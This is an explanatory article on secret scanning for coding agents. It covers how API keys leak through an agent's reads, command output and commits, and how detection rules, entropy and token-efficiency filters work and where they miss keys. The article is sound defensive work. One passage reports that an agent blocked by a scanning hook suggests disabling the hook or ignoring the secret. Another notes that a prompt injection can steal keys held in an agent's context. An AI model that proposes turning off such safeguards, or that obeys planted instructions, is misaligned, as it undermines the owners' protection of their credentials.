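# Secret scanning for code and commands written by coding agents

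## How secrets get into an agent's work, and what a scanner does about it

Secret scanning is the automated search of text for passwords, API keys and other strings that give access to a computer system. A secret scanner either reports what it finds or blocks the step that would spread it. Companies mostly scan source code, since software needs credentials to reach databases, cloud providers and payment services, and programmers sometimes leave those credentials in the files they share. Coding agents, AI systems that write software largely by themselves, can make the same mistake. They also run commands and pass what they read to a language model, so credentials can leak in more ways.

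### What a secret is, and who can use it

A secret is a string that grants access to a system. GitHub's *Secret leakage risks* lists the usual examples: API keys and tokens, database passwords and connection strings, cloud credentials, certificates and encryption keys. A program sends an API key to another company's service to show which account it is acting for. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds session tokens, the recovery phrases of cryptocurrency wallets, and webhook secrets, which a program uses to check that an automatic message came from the service it names.

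Most of these strings work for anybody who has them. *RFC 6750* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), an internet standard for access tokens, defines a "bearer token" as one that any possessor can use in any way that any other possessor can, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. A copy works as well as the original, and the owner notices nothing when someone makes one. With private keys for logging in to servers, the holder signs with the key instead of sending it, but someone who copies the key file can sign just as well. Owners can limit the damage in advance. The payment company Stripe, for instance, lets customers tie a key to particular IP addresses or give it only a few permissions, according to its *Best practices for managing secret API keys*.

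### What a coding agent does with a project

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a project, edits files, runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and commits code with little or no step-by-step human direction. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, repeatedly gathers information, acts and checks the result. It can run any command its user could run from the terminal, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*.

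How closely people watch a coding agent varies a good deal. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) defines six levels of autonomy, L0 to L5. At L3 a person supervises the session and approves individual commands or risky steps, while at L4 the person looks only at the finished outcome. The level depends on how someone uses the agent, so the same product can run at either. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in a mode where an automatic classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones, instead of asking the user each time.

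There may be nobody watching when a key appears in an agent's work, and the agent can usually find one without much searching. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for tying agents' credentials to hardware, describes four classes of failure. One is secrets that work from anywhere and that the agent, the programs it starts and other code on the same machine can all read.

### One task, from the request to the pull request

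In an invented example, a small online shop's card payments through Stripe start failing after a software upgrade. A developer tells a coding agent to fix the integration and open a pull request, then leaves it to run.

The agent first reads `.env`, a plain text file in which developers keep settings, with one name and value per line. One line holds `STRIPE_SECRET_KEY=` followed by the shop's key, which begins with `sk_live_`. That prefix marks a live secret key, which gives access to everything in Stripe's API, according to Stripe's *Authentication*. The developer should have kept a test key there instead, which would begin with `sk_test_`. Next the agent runs a shell command that sends a test request to Stripe, with a debugging option that prints the whole request, including the key. The request succeeds, so the key works and the fault lies in the upgraded program, which no longer loads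 `.env`. The agent writes the key directly into `config/payments.json`, and the payment tests pass. It then commits the change, pushes it and opens a pull request.

Those last steps use git, the program most software projects use to track their versions. In GitHub's terms, a commit is a recorded change to one or more files, with its own identifier. A push sends commits from the local machine to a remote copy of the repository, which is the project's folder and its history. A pull request is a proposed change to a repository, which collaborators discuss and then accept or reject. A hook is a script that git runs at a set point in a command and that can stop the command.

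A scanner could look at eight points in this task, and the text it would have to work on differs each time.

| Point in the task | Text a scanner could check | Is the key in it? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer sends the request | The prompt | No, unless the developer pasted it in with an error message |
| Before the agent reads `.env` | The whole file | Yes, next to its name |
| Before the shell command runs | The command line | Only if the agent typed the key itself and not the variable's name |
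| After the shell command runs | The command's output | Yes, because of the debugging option |
| Before the agent writes the config file | The new contents | Yes |
| Commit | The lines the agent is about to record | Yes |
| Push | Every commit on its way to the server | Yes, even if a later commit removes it |
| Pull request | Changed lines, title, description, comments | Yes in the changed lines; in the description too if the agent pasted its test command there |

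Developers normally tell git to ignore `.env` to keep its contents out of the repository, so a scanner that works on commits never examines that file. It can detect the key only once the key appears in something that is committed. On the command line, an agent can write `$STRIPE_SECRET_KEY` in place of the key, and the shell fills in the value only when the command runs. A scanner that checks the command beforehand finds only the variable name and doesn't flag it.

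The command's output is the easiest of the eight to overlook because the agent reads it but no file in the repository keeps it. Jha and colleagues point out that repository scanning examines stored files, so it misses secrets that an agent leaks through output nobody saves in a form a scanner could check.

The push row is there because git keeps history. If the agent commits a key, deletes it in a second commit and pushes both, the first commit still holds the key, and anyone who can read the repository can read that commit. GitHub warns that such copies also spread to forks (other people's copies of the repository), backups and the logs of automated builds, and that the owner must revoke and replace the key as well as delete it. People have long made the same mistake. GitHub's list of the ways secrets enter repositories includes credentials that someone adds during local testing and then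 commits by accident.

A scanner on the server can search widely. GitHub's scanner searches a repository's entire history on all branches, as well as the titles, descriptions and comments of pull requests, according to GitHub's *About secret scanning*.

### Scanning comes after reading

Now suppose the shop has a scanner on its commits. It detects the key in `config/payments.json` and blocks the commit, so the key does not reach GitHub. But the agent had read `.env` several steps earlier, and a commit scanner detects a secret only after the agent has read it.

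An agent can expose a secret just by reading it, because whatever it reads goes into the model's context window, the text the model works from, and for most agents the model runs on another company's servers. Chen and colleagues describe how agent software also captures what a program prints and feeds it to the model, so an ordinary debugging line that prints a key exposes it. If a tool reads a `.env` file or a command prints a credential, Claude Code also writes the value to a session transcript, which is unencrypted and protected only by the operating system's file permissions, according to Anthropic's *Claude directory*.

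Claude Code keeps local transcripts for 30 days by default. For the copies Anthropic holds, the company's *Data usage* gives a standard retention period of 30 days for business customers and five years for consumers who let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. Some enterprise customers can arrange for no retention. So by the time the scanner refuses the shop's commit, the key may already be in a local transcript and in Anthropic's stored data, neither of which the scanner controls.

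However, agents also have hooks, which are scripts that run before or after the agent uses a tool, and a scanner can use one to check a file before the agent opens it. *Prevent leaks with AI Hooks*, from the scanning company GitGuardian, describes its hooks for Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and several other agents, and Sonar's *Secrets scanning* describes similar checks. In the shop's case, such a hook would have stopped the agent from reading `.env` if the scanner had detected the key.

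Secrets in command output are harder to stop, because nobody knows what a command will print until it has run. A few agents then let the hook withhold the output from the model, but with most, the hook can only notify the developer that the model has received a secret. Withholding it from the model doesn't keep it off the disk in Codex or Mistral Vibe, which both save the unaltered text in a session file, and GitGuardian has no hook to prevent that.

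Exposing a key to a model provider matters much less than publishing it on the open internet. GitGuardian still advises customers to treat a secret that has reached the model as exposed and to replace it, though it does not consider a copy in a local session file reason enough to do so. The company sells the hooks discussed here, so readers can give its advice a little less weight.

But a key in the context window can also be stolen through a later prompt injection, which is text planted in a file or web page that the model follows as if it were an instruction. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) observes that this attack requires no access to the machine's files. The same paper found that actual leaks through printed output were rare among the skills it examined, which are add-on packages of instructions and scripts for agents. Replacing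 a key that opens the shop's whole Stripe account still seems sensible, even though the scanner stopped the commit.

### How a scanner decides, and the two ways it can be wrong

Scanners rely mainly on three kinds of detector. A pattern detector looks for a known format, such as the `sk_live_` at the start of the shop's key. It suits provider-specific secrets, whose format identifies the service that issued them. A randomness detector looks for strings too jumbled to be words or ordinary code, often by measuring their entropy. It can find some generic secrets, which have no identifying format. A live check tests whether a string found by another detector still works by sending a request to the issuing service, so it can tell a working key from a cancelled one. Most scanners combine these methods, and GitHub also offers an AI detector for passwords, which may have neither a fixed format nor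 much randomness.

Scanners are judged by precision, the share of a scanner's reports that are real secrets, and recall, the share of the real secrets present that it reports. Say the shop's agents put ten real secrets into their commits over a year, and the scanner reports sixteen strings, of which eight are real. Its precision is 8 out of 16, or 50%, and its recall is 8 out of 10, or 80%. The other eight reports are false alarms, such as a made-up key in the documentation or a long file identifier, and the scanner missed two real secrets.

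Raising precision tends to lower recall. If the shop tightened the rules until the scanner reported only six strings, all of them real, precision would rise to 100% and recall would fall to 60%. GitHub makes this trade-off deliberately. An Amazon cloud credential consists of an identifier and a secret, and GitHub raises an alert only when it finds both in the same file, according to GitHub's *Secret scanning detection scope*. This reduces false alarms but misses any pair split between two files. Similarly, push protection, GitHub's check on incoming pushes, blocks only the patterns that produce the fewest false positives.

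Both kinds of error do more harm when the agent works alone. A developer who reads a change before committing it may notice a secret the scanner missed, such as an `sk_live_` key in a configuration file. At L4, nobody reads the change until the pull request, and by then the push has already put the key on the server.

A false alarm irritates a developer at the keyboard for a few seconds, but an unattended agent may have no good way past it. GitGuardian's *Invalid secrets no longer block your developers and AI coding agents* (2026), a release note for a feature meant to reduce needless blocks, reports that when a hook stops an agent over a key that no longer works, the agent can neither replace the key nor remove it from its environment, so it suggests disabling the hook or ignoring the secret. According to GitGuardian, developers who meet a few such blocks a day turn the hooks off themselves,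 and the hooks then no longer catch real secrets.

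## Writing and testing rules for credentials with a known format

A detection rule defines one kind of secret for a scanner to find. GitLab, a code host, supplies more than 200 rules by default, but *Detected secrets* warns that rule-based scanning misses any secret that matches no rule. A rule can also miss a key it was written to detect. That failure is harder to notice because the rule is in the configuration and passes its tests.

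### The parts of a rule

The rule below is a made-up example that finds GitHub personal access tokens, which let a program act on GitHub as the person who created the token. It uses the configuration format of Gitleaks, a popular open-source scanner.

```toml
[[rules]]
id = "github-personal-access-token"
keywords = ["ghp_"]
regex = '''(ghp_[0-9A-Za-z]{36})(?:[^0-9A-Za-z_]|$)'''
secretGroup = 1
tags = ["critical"]

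[[rules.allowlists]]
regexes = ['''ghp_EXAMPLE''']
```

Suppose the shop's coding agent writes one of these tokens, in quotation marks, into a build script. Gitleaks first searches the text for the keyword `ghp_`, which is a quick string comparison. According to the Gitleaks documentation, the scanner tries the regular expression only on text that contains the keyword.

A badly chosen keyword can therefore make the scanner skip a rule it needs. GitLab 17.6.5, an older release, uses the keyword `sendgrid` in its rule for SendGrid, an email-sending service whose keys begin with `SG.`. If a settings file stores the key as `EMAIL_KEY` and never mentions SendGrid, the scanner skips the rule and misses the key.

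The next part is the regular expression, a compact notation for text patterns. Here `[0-9A-Za-z]{36}` matches exactly 36 letters or digits after `ghp_`. The last part, `(?:[^0-9A-Za-z_]|$)`, requires the text either to end there or to continue with a character other than a letter, digit or underscore. Without it, the rule would also match the first 40 characters of a longer string.

The match now includes the closing quotation mark, which is not part of the token. The parentheses around the token form a capture group, and `secretGroup = 1` makes Gitleaks treat only that group as the secret. Capture groups matter more for keys without a prefix. For example, keys for the monitoring service Datadog are just 32 hexadecimal digits, so GitLab's *Rule Development Process* recommends matching a name such as `dd_api_key`, then a colon or equals sign, then the digits, and capturing only the digits.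 A rule written this way misses a Datadog key in a comment or a function argument.

The allowlist holds exceptions. This one drops any finding whose secret contains `ghp_EXAMPLE`, a placeholder from the documentation. Allowlists can also exempt specific files, specific commits, or secrets that contain certain words. By default, Gitleaks exempts a finding that meets any one of these criteria. If someone lists both a placeholder and the `tests/` folder, intending to exempt only the placeholder in that folder, Gitleaks also exempts every real token there. Setting `condition = "AND"` prevents this.

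Severity determines how urgently someone reviews a finding and sometimes whether the scanner blocks anything. Gitleaks rules have no severity field, so the example records it in a tag. GitLab bases severity on what an attacker could do with the credential, and uses a separate tag, `gitlab_blocking`, to mark rules that are allowed to block a push.

### Why issuers add prefixes and checksums

GitHub's older tokens were strings of 40 hexadecimal digits, the same form Git uses to identify commits, so a scanner could not tell a token from a commit identifier by its appearance. In 2021 GitHub gave each type of token a prefix, such as `ghp_` for personal access tokens and `ghs_` for tokens that installed apps use. GitHub says it included an underscore because Base64, a common way of writing binary data as text, does not use that character, so encoded data should not contain `ghp_` by accident. It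 expected the prefix alone to cut its scanner's false-positive rate to 0.5%.

A new token still has 40 characters: a four-character prefix, 30 random characters, and a six-character checksum. Anyone can compute the checksum from the rest of the token, so a scanner can recalculate it and discard a made-up token without contacting GitHub. A random imitation would pass about once in 57 billion tries, because each of the six checksum characters has 62 possible values. The new tokens are also harder to guess than the old ones, with 178 bits of randomness instead of 160, because each random character has 62 possible values instead of 16.

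A regular expression cannot compute a checksum, and the Gitleaks rule format has no field for one. A team that wants to use the checksum has to add its own code to run after the match.

A prefix helps scanners detect only the tokens that have one. In *Authentication token format updates are generally available* (2021), GitHub urged users to replace their existing tokens with ones that secret scanning could detect. GitHub (2021) later moved npm, a registry of JavaScript packages, to the same format. Until then, npm tokens had been UUIDs, a standard identifier format that software uses for many purposes.

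Some prefixes belong to more than one service. The `sk_live_` at the start of the shop's Stripe key also begins keys from a company called Apideck, and `sk-` begins keys from DeepSeek as well as older ones from OpenAI, according to Semgrep's *Secrets Story* (2025). Scanners often handle this by requiring the service's name near the key. For example, a rule might look for `deepseek` in the 40 characters before it. But developers often use DeepSeek through OpenAI's software library, and their code then has the name after the key, in the web address, so the rule misses it. OpenAI's newer keys contain a fixed string, `T3BlbkFJ`, in the middle, so a rule can identify them without checking the surrounding text.

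Formats also change after someone has written a rule. GitHub (2026) announced in April that `ghs_` tokens, including the one it gives to automated builds, would grow from 40 characters to about 520. The new tokens consist of `ghs_`, the app's identifier, an underscore and a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed token in three parts separated by dots. The rule for `ghs_` tokens in GitLab 17.6.5 requires 36 letters or digits immediately after `ghs_`, so the underscore after the app's identifier stops it from matching the new tokens. GitHub (2026) has since recommended the regular expression `ghs_[A-Za-z0-9\.\-_]{36,}`, which matches both formats.

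### Credentials that come in two parts

GitHub raises an alert for Amazon credentials only when the identifier and the secret are in the same file, because neither grants access without the other. But a coding agent can easily split the pair while tidying up. If it puts the identifier in `deploy.yml` and the secret in `settings.json`, GitHub raises no alert, even though anyone who can read the repository can combine them. GitHub also raises no alert if the two are in different repositories.

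Gitleaks lets the user decide how close the halves must be. Version 8.28.0, from July 2025, introduced composite rules, which report one match only if a second rule also matches nearby. The user can set a maximum distance in lines or characters, or accept a match anywhere in the same fragment, the piece of text that Gitleaks processes at one time. A fragment may be only part of a file, so even the loosest setting won't join halves in separate files. A team worried about split pairs could add a low-severity rule for a lone identifier and have someone look for the missing half. That rule would raise more false alarms, so I would not let it block anything.

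### A key that ends in a hyphen

Many rules end with `\b`, which matches a word boundary, the position between a word character (a letter, digit or underscore) and anything else. It is meant to stop a rule from matching part of a longer string. In `"AIza…x"`, a Google Cloud key in quotation marks, there is a boundary between the final `x` and the closing quotation mark. But some keys can end in a hyphen. Neither a hyphen nor a quotation mark is a word character, so there is no boundary between them and the match fails.

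Tests rarely reveal this, because rule writers usually try a rule on one or two quoted keys that happen to end in a letter or digit. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (Mishra, 2026) systematically varied the text around the keys. It mainly tested GitHub Autopilot, Mishra's own open-source scanner, which has 43 rules. The study covered 24 of them, leaving out rules that need a particular word beside the key and rules for structures such as database addresses.

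For each rule, a program generated keys from the rule's regular expression and placed them in twelve contexts. Ten were ordinary, such as assignments with and without quotation marks, lines in YAML, JSON and `.env` files, a function argument, a list and a web address. In the other two, Mishra made the key end in an underscore or a hyphen. He tested 120 keys for each combination of rule and context, except where the rule didn't allow that ending. A key counted as detected only if its own rule reported it.

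The detection rate was at least 0.9976 in each of the ten ordinary contexts, 1.0000 for keys ending in an underscore, and 0.5233 for keys ending in a hyphen. The hyphen figure is an average over only five rules, because the other 19 don't allow a key to end in a hyphen. Each of the five missed at least some of these keys, and the few failures in the ordinary contexts also came from these rules.

| Key | Characters the rule requires at the end | Rule fires if the key ends in a hyphen | Result when it doesn't fire | Share of all keys affected |
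|---|---|---|---|---|
| SendGrid | exactly 43 | 0% | No report | 1 in 64 |
| Google Cloud | exactly 35 | 0% | Medium severity instead of high | 1 in 64 |
| OpenAI, newer format | 50 or more | 84.2% | Medium severity instead of critical | about 1 in 400 |
| JWT | 10 or more | 88.3% | No report | 1 in 548 or none, depending on the signature |
| Google OAuth | 68 or more | 89.2% | No report | 1 in 591 |

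The SendGrid and Google Cloud rules use a fixed quantifier, such as `{43}`, which matches an exact number of characters. If there is no boundary after the 43rd character, the match fails. A variable quantifier such as `{50,}` matches 50 or more characters, so the scanner can drop the final hyphen from the match and check for a boundary one character earlier. It usually finds one, unless the key was already at the minimum length.

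In those matches, the scanner reports the key without its last character, so the percentages overstate its success. If the scanner sends the shortened key to the issuer for a live check, the issuer will reject it, and the scanner may label a working key as invalid.

Autopilot's fallback rule for random-looking strings catches some keys that its other rules miss. It reports Google Cloud and OpenAI keys at medium severity, but it cannot detect the other three because its pattern does not allow dots.

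The last column gives the marginal rate, which takes into account how often keys end in a hyphen at all. SendGrid keys draw on 64 characters, one of which is the hyphen. If SendGrid picks each with equal probability, one key in 64 ends in a hyphen, and Autopilot misses every one of those. (Mishra gives no marginal rate for OpenAI keys; the one in the table follows from the same calculation.)

JWTs are a special case because those signed with HS256, the common type, can never end in a hyphen. Each character of the signature encodes six bits, so the 256-bit signature fills 42 characters and leaves four bits for the last one. Two zeros pad out that character, so its number in the 64-character alphabet must be a multiple of four, and the hyphen is number 62. HS384 signatures fill their last character completely, so they can end in a hyphen, and the rule misses one such token in 548.

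Only one key in 64 is affected, but if the shop's SendGrid key ends in a hyphen, Autopilot will miss it every time an agent commits it in quotation marks.

Other scanners have the same weakness. Semgrep, which sells its own secret scanner, found that some competitors missed NVIDIA keys ending in a hyphen. GitLab's guide warns that `\b` can cause missed secrets, but in version 17.6.5 the rule for GitLab's own personal access tokens ends in `\b`. That rule requires exactly 20 characters, which can include hyphens, so it can miss a token that ends in one.

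Requiring a boundary before a key can also make a rule miss it. Semgrep searched public GitHub repositories for keys directly next to letters or digits and found hundreds that still worked. In some, a line break written as `\n` put the letter `n` right before `ghp_`. In others, the key followed a terminal colour code, which ends in `m`. None of the competing scanners Semgrep tried detected the working GitHub tokens in this collection. Because Semgrep looked for keys that boundaries would hide, its results don't show how common such keys are, but coding agents handle a lot of terminal output and escaped text, where they can occur. For a prefix as distinctive as `ghp_`, Semgrep advises dropping the boundaries and matching the exact length. In the example rule, that means deleting everything after the capture group.

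### A repair that broke two rules

Mishra tried two replacements for the final `\b`. The first, `(?=[^\w-]|$)`, requires the next character to be neither a word character nor a hyphen. It fixed all five rules in all twelve contexts and added no findings on 292,527 lines of real code.

The first repair also created a new fault. Mishra tested keys that end in a letter or digit and are followed by text such as `-suffix`. The original rules detected these keys, but with the first repair, the SendGrid and Google Cloud rules missed every one. This happened because the repair rejects any following hyphen, and a fixed quantifier prevents the rule from matching a shorter string instead. The second replacement, `(?![A-Za-z0-9_])`, requires only that no word character follows the key. It passed both tests, and Mishra recommends it.

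However, Gitleaks users can't copy either replacement, because both use lookahead, which checks the next character without including it in the match. Neither Gitleaks nor GitLab supports lookahead. The ending of the example rule, `(?:[^0-9A-Za-z_]|$)`, should have the same effect, because it includes the next character in the match but the capture group leaves it out. Mishra did not test this version, so anyone who adopts it should run both tests first.

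### Why Gitleaks missed keys before a comma

Mishra tested two other scanners, Gitleaks 8.21.2 and TruffleHog 3.82.13, in the same contexts, using ten types of key. Final hyphens did not stop Gitleaks from detecting keys. But when a key was passed as a function argument without quotation marks, Gitleaks detected only three of the nine types it otherwise recognised, missing every key from Amazon, Google Cloud, npm, Stripe and SendGrid, and every JWT.

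The rules for these six types match a key only if it is followed by a quotation mark, white space, a backtick, a semicolon, one of a few other characters, or the end of the text. They miss a key followed by a comma, any closing bracket, an ampersand, a slash or a question mark. The rules for the two GitHub tokens and the Slack token don't restrict what follows the key, and they worked everywhere.

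This fault matters less in ordinary source code, because programmers usually put keys in quotation marks, so the character after the key is a quotation mark. Gitleaks would have caught the shop's key in `config/payments.json`. The fault matters when the key itself is not in quotation marks, as in a web address containing `?key=SECRET&next=1`, a comma-separated file, or a shell command that an agent has put together.

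The version Mishra tested dates from October 2024, and Gitleaks has changed a good deal since. The package history kept by openSUSE (2025), a Linux distribution, lists a fix in the next release, 8.21.3, for detecting Amazon tokens in web addresses. That release also added a function that generates several sample secrets for a rule (Gitleaks' *utils*, 2025). Version 8.23.2 simplified the shared ending of the rules. But the history lists no general fix for commas and brackets up to version 8.30.0, from November 2025, so it is unclear whether the other five types still have the fault. A user can check this in a minute by scanning a file that has one fake key of each type followed by a comma.

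Custom rules need the same check, because neither updating Gitleaks nor switching to Betterleaks, a successor from the original author of Gitleaks, changes them. Rice promises in *Introducing Betterleaks, an open source secrets scanner by the author of Gitleaks* that old configurations will keep working, so any faulty endings in them will presumably carry over.

### What the comparison can and cannot show

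TruffleHog passed every boundary test for the types it detected, but with one key per file it detected only six of the ten. Much of this shortfall came from testing each key alone. Mishra inferred from the results, without reading the source code, that TruffleHog looks for related credentials together. Its detection rate rose from 0.667 for a key alone to 0.833 when the key's companion was present, and to 1.000 when several credentials shared a file. In a realistic settings file it was 0.828. TruffleHog never detected Amazon keys alone, but always did when the secret half was present. The tests also ran without live checks, which TruffleHog normally uses.

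On the same 400 generated keys, 40 of each type, Autopilot detected all of them and TruffleHog detected 60%. Gitleaks detected 80% when Mishra built the JWTs from random characters and 90% when they were properly structured, because its JWT rule checks a token's internal structure. Autopilot's looser rules matched every key, but they also produced 17 false alarms on 700 lines without real keys, while the other two scanners produced none.

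These figures favour Mishra's own scanner, but Mishra declines to rank the three. Each scanner detected either all 40 keys of a type or none, so the test amounts to ten observations, not 400. The largest gap was between Autopilot and TruffleHog. Autopilot detected four types that TruffleHog missed, and TruffleHog detected none that Autopilot missed. If the two scanners were equally good, a split that uneven would still occur one time in eight (p = 0.125). The ranking matters little to someone choosing a scanner, who needs one that detects keys for the services their project uses.

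The false-alarm results reversed on real code. In the 292,527 lines from four Python projects, Autopilot produced 10 findings, Gitleaks 61 and TruffleHog 68. But one of the projects was Autopilot itself. Its repository contains many fake keys for testing, and its scanner has exceptions for the files that hold them. Without that project, Autopilot had 10 findings, Gitleaks 12 and TruffleHog 27, so Autopilot's advantage over Gitleaks nearly disappeared. All ten of Autopilot's findings were false, and six were copies of one sample database address in the documentation.

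### Testing a new rule

Mishra's method generates test keys from the rule's own expression, so it cannot detect when that expression is out of date. A rule for the old `ghs_` tokens would pass every test and miss every token in the new format. The procedure below therefore starts from the issuer's format and combines Mishra's tests with those that GitLab and Semgrep recommend.

1. Find the issuer's description of the key: its prefix, permitted characters and length. Include older formats that still work, and write a separate expression for each if their lengths differ.

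2. Generate about a hundred fake keys per format from that description. Force some to end in each punctuation mark the format allows, since a hundred random keys would include only one or two that end in a hyphen. Generate them when the test runs and don't save them in the repository, where the scanner would report them.

3. Check that every key, or the text that always accompanies it, contains one of the rule's keywords. GitLab does this automatically with random samples. The check would have exposed the SendGrid rule whose keyword was not part of the key.

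4. Put the keys into the kinds of text the agent produces: source code, JSON, YAML, `.env` lines, web addresses, shell commands and terminal output. Vary the characters on both sides, including commas, brackets, ampersands, hyphens and a preceding `\n`. Give the variable a neutral name such as `cfg_value`. Mishra's first attempt used `SECRET`, which set off the scanner's generic rules and made every specific rule appear to work.

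5. Count a test as passed only if the new rule itself fires, reports the whole key and assigns the right severity. For a pair, test the two halves together, apart in one file, and in separate files.

6. Run the rule on real code and documentation and read what it reports. GitLab requires at least 70% precision in one of its tests before it accepts a rule, though a rule that will block an unattended agent should do better than that. Put a realistic fake key in each place the allowlist exempts, to see how much the exceptions let through.

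7. Let the rule report for a while before it blocks anything. GitHub does something similar: in March 2026 it was holding new detectors for Netlify, Twitch and two other services in an "observation mode" until it had validated them.

8. Repeat the tests whenever someone edits the rule, updates the scanner or learns that the issuer has changed its format. Mishra's full set for 24 rules ran in under twenty seconds, so it can run automatically with every change.

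## Finding secrets that have no fixed format

Many secrets, especially passwords, have no fixed format for a detection rule to match. Samsung's *CredData (Credential Dataset)* is a collection of open-source code in which reviewers marked the lines that seem to contain credentials. Of the 4,583 lines marked in the April 2022 version, more than half (2,451) are in the categories for passwords and generic secrets, and only 327 are in the category for keys with a known pattern.

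Suppose the shop's coding agent writes these two lines into a settings file:

```yaml
db_password: winterboots24
cache_key: 1da177e4c3f41524e886b7f1b8a0c1fc7321cac2
```

The first is the password to the customer database. The second is harmless because it is only a git commit identifier that the agent used to label some cached files. Scanners usually handle such lines in two steps. A broad regular expression captures candidates, for example any value assigned to a name that contains `password`, `key` or `token`. A filter then discards those that don't look like secrets.

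### Entropy and its length limit

The usual filter is Shannon entropy, which measures in bits per character how evenly a string's characters are distributed:

H = Σ pᵢ × log₂(1/pᵢ)

The sum runs over the different characters in the string, and pᵢ is the share of the string that character i makes up. (Textbooks usually write the same formula as −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.)

The sample password `cackle!`, from the documentation of Samsung's scanner CredSweeper, has seven characters. The `c` occurs twice, so it contributes 2/7 × log₂(7/2), or 0.516 bits, to the string's entropy. The other five characters occur once each and contribute 1/7 × log₂ 7, or 0.401 bits, apiece, which brings the total to 2.52 bits. In `xA9fP2qL0sRw`, all twelve characters are different, so the total is log₂ 12, or 3.58 bits. Gitleaks uses a cutoff of 3.5 for generic secrets, so it would keep the second string and discard the first.

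The formula also limits how high a short string can score. Entropy is a weighted average of the values log₂(1/pᵢ). Each distinct character in a string of length n makes up at least 1/n of the string, so each value is at most log₂ n, and so is their average. A string reaches this limit only if no character repeats.

An 11-character string can score at most 3.46 bits, so no string shorter than 12 characters can pass a cutoff of 3.5, however random it is. A 12-character string passes only if no character repeats, because a single repeat lowers its score from 3.58 to 3.42. About two thirds of random 12-character strings of letters and digits contain a repeat, so the filter would discard most passwords that a password manager generates at that length.

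Long strings have the opposite problem, because they pass whether or not they are random. The commit identifier in the settings file scores 3.70 bits and `winterboots24` scores 3.39, so on the shop's two lines the filter reports the harmless value and discards the password. A string of hexadecimal digits can't score above 4, since there are only 16 different digits, and a string of 40 usually scores around 3.7. Many real keys, such as the 32-digit Datadog keys, score about the same, so no cutoff can separate them from commit identifiers. Ordinary code can score even higher. For example, the function name `updateCustomerShippingAddress` scores 3.93.

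### Token efficiency

Entropy depends only on character counts, so shuffling the letters of `updateCustomerShippingAddress` leaves it at 3.93. A person recognises the name as harmless because it consists of English words. Rice's *Rare Not Random* describes a filter that uses the same clue, following a suggestion from a Gitleaks user.

The filter uses a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces called tokens before a language model processes it. Many tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a large body of text. Common words become single tokens. In cl100k_base, the OpenAI tokenizer that Rice used, `password`, `github` and `function` are one token each. Random strings contain few common sequences, so they break into almost as many tokens as they have characters.

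Token efficiency is a string's length divided by its number of tokens. Rice chose a cutoff of 2.5 and treated anything below it as a likely secret. The strings below are Rice's, and the figures are calculated from the token lists in the post.

| String | Length | Entropy | Passes entropy filter (3.5) | Tokens | Token efficiency | Passes token filter (2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `ghp_xK7mP9qL2wR5nT3vJ8fY` | 24 | 4.58 | Yes | 22 | 1.09 | Yes |
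| `kj2h3f2fuaafewa` | 15 | 3.14 | No | 11 | 1.36 | Yes |
| `U@kkf8fo!!` | 10 | 2.72 | No | 7 | 1.43 | Yes |
| `mcjrx4` | 6 | 2.58 | No | 4 | 1.50 | Yes |
| `Hello World` | 11 | 2.85 | No | 2 | 5.50 | No |
| `lookingatcomputer` | 17 | 3.69 | Yes | 3 | 5.67 | No |

Rice's text gives "Hello World" an efficiency of 3.7, based on three tokens, but lists only two tokens for it. The filter discards the string with either count.

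The two filters disagree on four of the six strings. Token efficiency keeps two short passwords and a run of random typing, all of which entropy discards, and it discards `lookingatcomputer`, which entropy keeps. Token efficiency takes 11.75 microseconds per string to calculate, compared with 4.55 for entropy, but the difference hardly matters because the regular expressions take up most of the scan time.

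Betterleaks, Rice's successor to Gitleaks, uses a slightly more complicated version. It first discards any candidate that contains a listed word of five or more letters, whatever its token efficiency. For candidates under 12 characters that contain a listed word of three or four letters, it lowers the cutoff from 2.5 to 2.1.

### How well the filters did on CredData

CredData comes from 297 public GitHub repositories with about 19.5 million lines of code. Samsung's team ran several scanners on them and reviewed the results by hand, labelling 73,842 lines in the 2022 version. A "true" label means a value looks like a real credential. Nobody tested whether the credentials worked, and the labelling rules count every credential in a test folder as real.

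Rice ran two tests on this dataset. In the first, the labelled values were already extracted from the code, and each filter only had to sort them into secrets and non-secrets. The token efficiency filter had 98.6% recall and 57.3% precision, with 7,894 false alarms. The entropy filter had 70.4% recall and 21.1% precision, with about 28,000 false alarms.

A simple word filter, which drops strings that contain more than one word of four or more letters, removes much of that difference in precision. It raises entropy's precision to 76.6%, close to the 80.4% for token efficiency. Recall still differs, at 67.1% for entropy and 95.8% for token efficiency, so the stronger argument for token efficiency is that it misses fewer secrets.

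The second test ran Betterleaks from start to finish, so its regular expressions had to find the secrets in the code first. All three runs used the same adjusted set of rules.

| Filter in Betterleaks | Secrets found | Secrets missed | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy only | 8,498 | 3,876 | 1,041 | 89.1% | 68.7% |
| Token efficiency only | 10,843 | 1,531 | 1,722 | 86.3% | 87.6% |
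| Token efficiency and a low entropy cutoff | 10,796 | 1,578 | 1,031 | 91.3% | 87.2% |

The last row is the result Rice puts forward for the scanner. It found 2,298 more secrets than entropy alone, with 10 fewer false alarms. Entropy is still useful because adding it to token efficiency removed 691 false alarms and lost only 47 secrets.

People often quote the 98.6% as the recall of Betterleaks, but it is the recall of the filter alone. The whole scanner's recall on the same dataset is 87.2%, so it misses about one secret in eight, compared with one in seventy for the filter. Rice's launch announcement makes the mistake easy because it gives 98.6% beside entropy's 70.4% without mentioning that the filter was given strings somebody else had already found. *Rare Not Random* does explain this.

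Two strings from the earlier table show why some of the other secrets are missed. Gitleaks' generic rule captures only values of 10 to 150 characters, made up of letters, digits, underscores, dots, equals signs and hyphens. `mcjrx4` is too short, and `U@kkf8fo!!` contains `@` and `!`, which the rule doesn't allow. Both count as successes for token efficiency in the first test, but a scanner with that rule would report neither. Rice suggests that a better filter would let rule writers loosen the pattern, because the filter could remove the extra false matches.

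### How far to trust these figures

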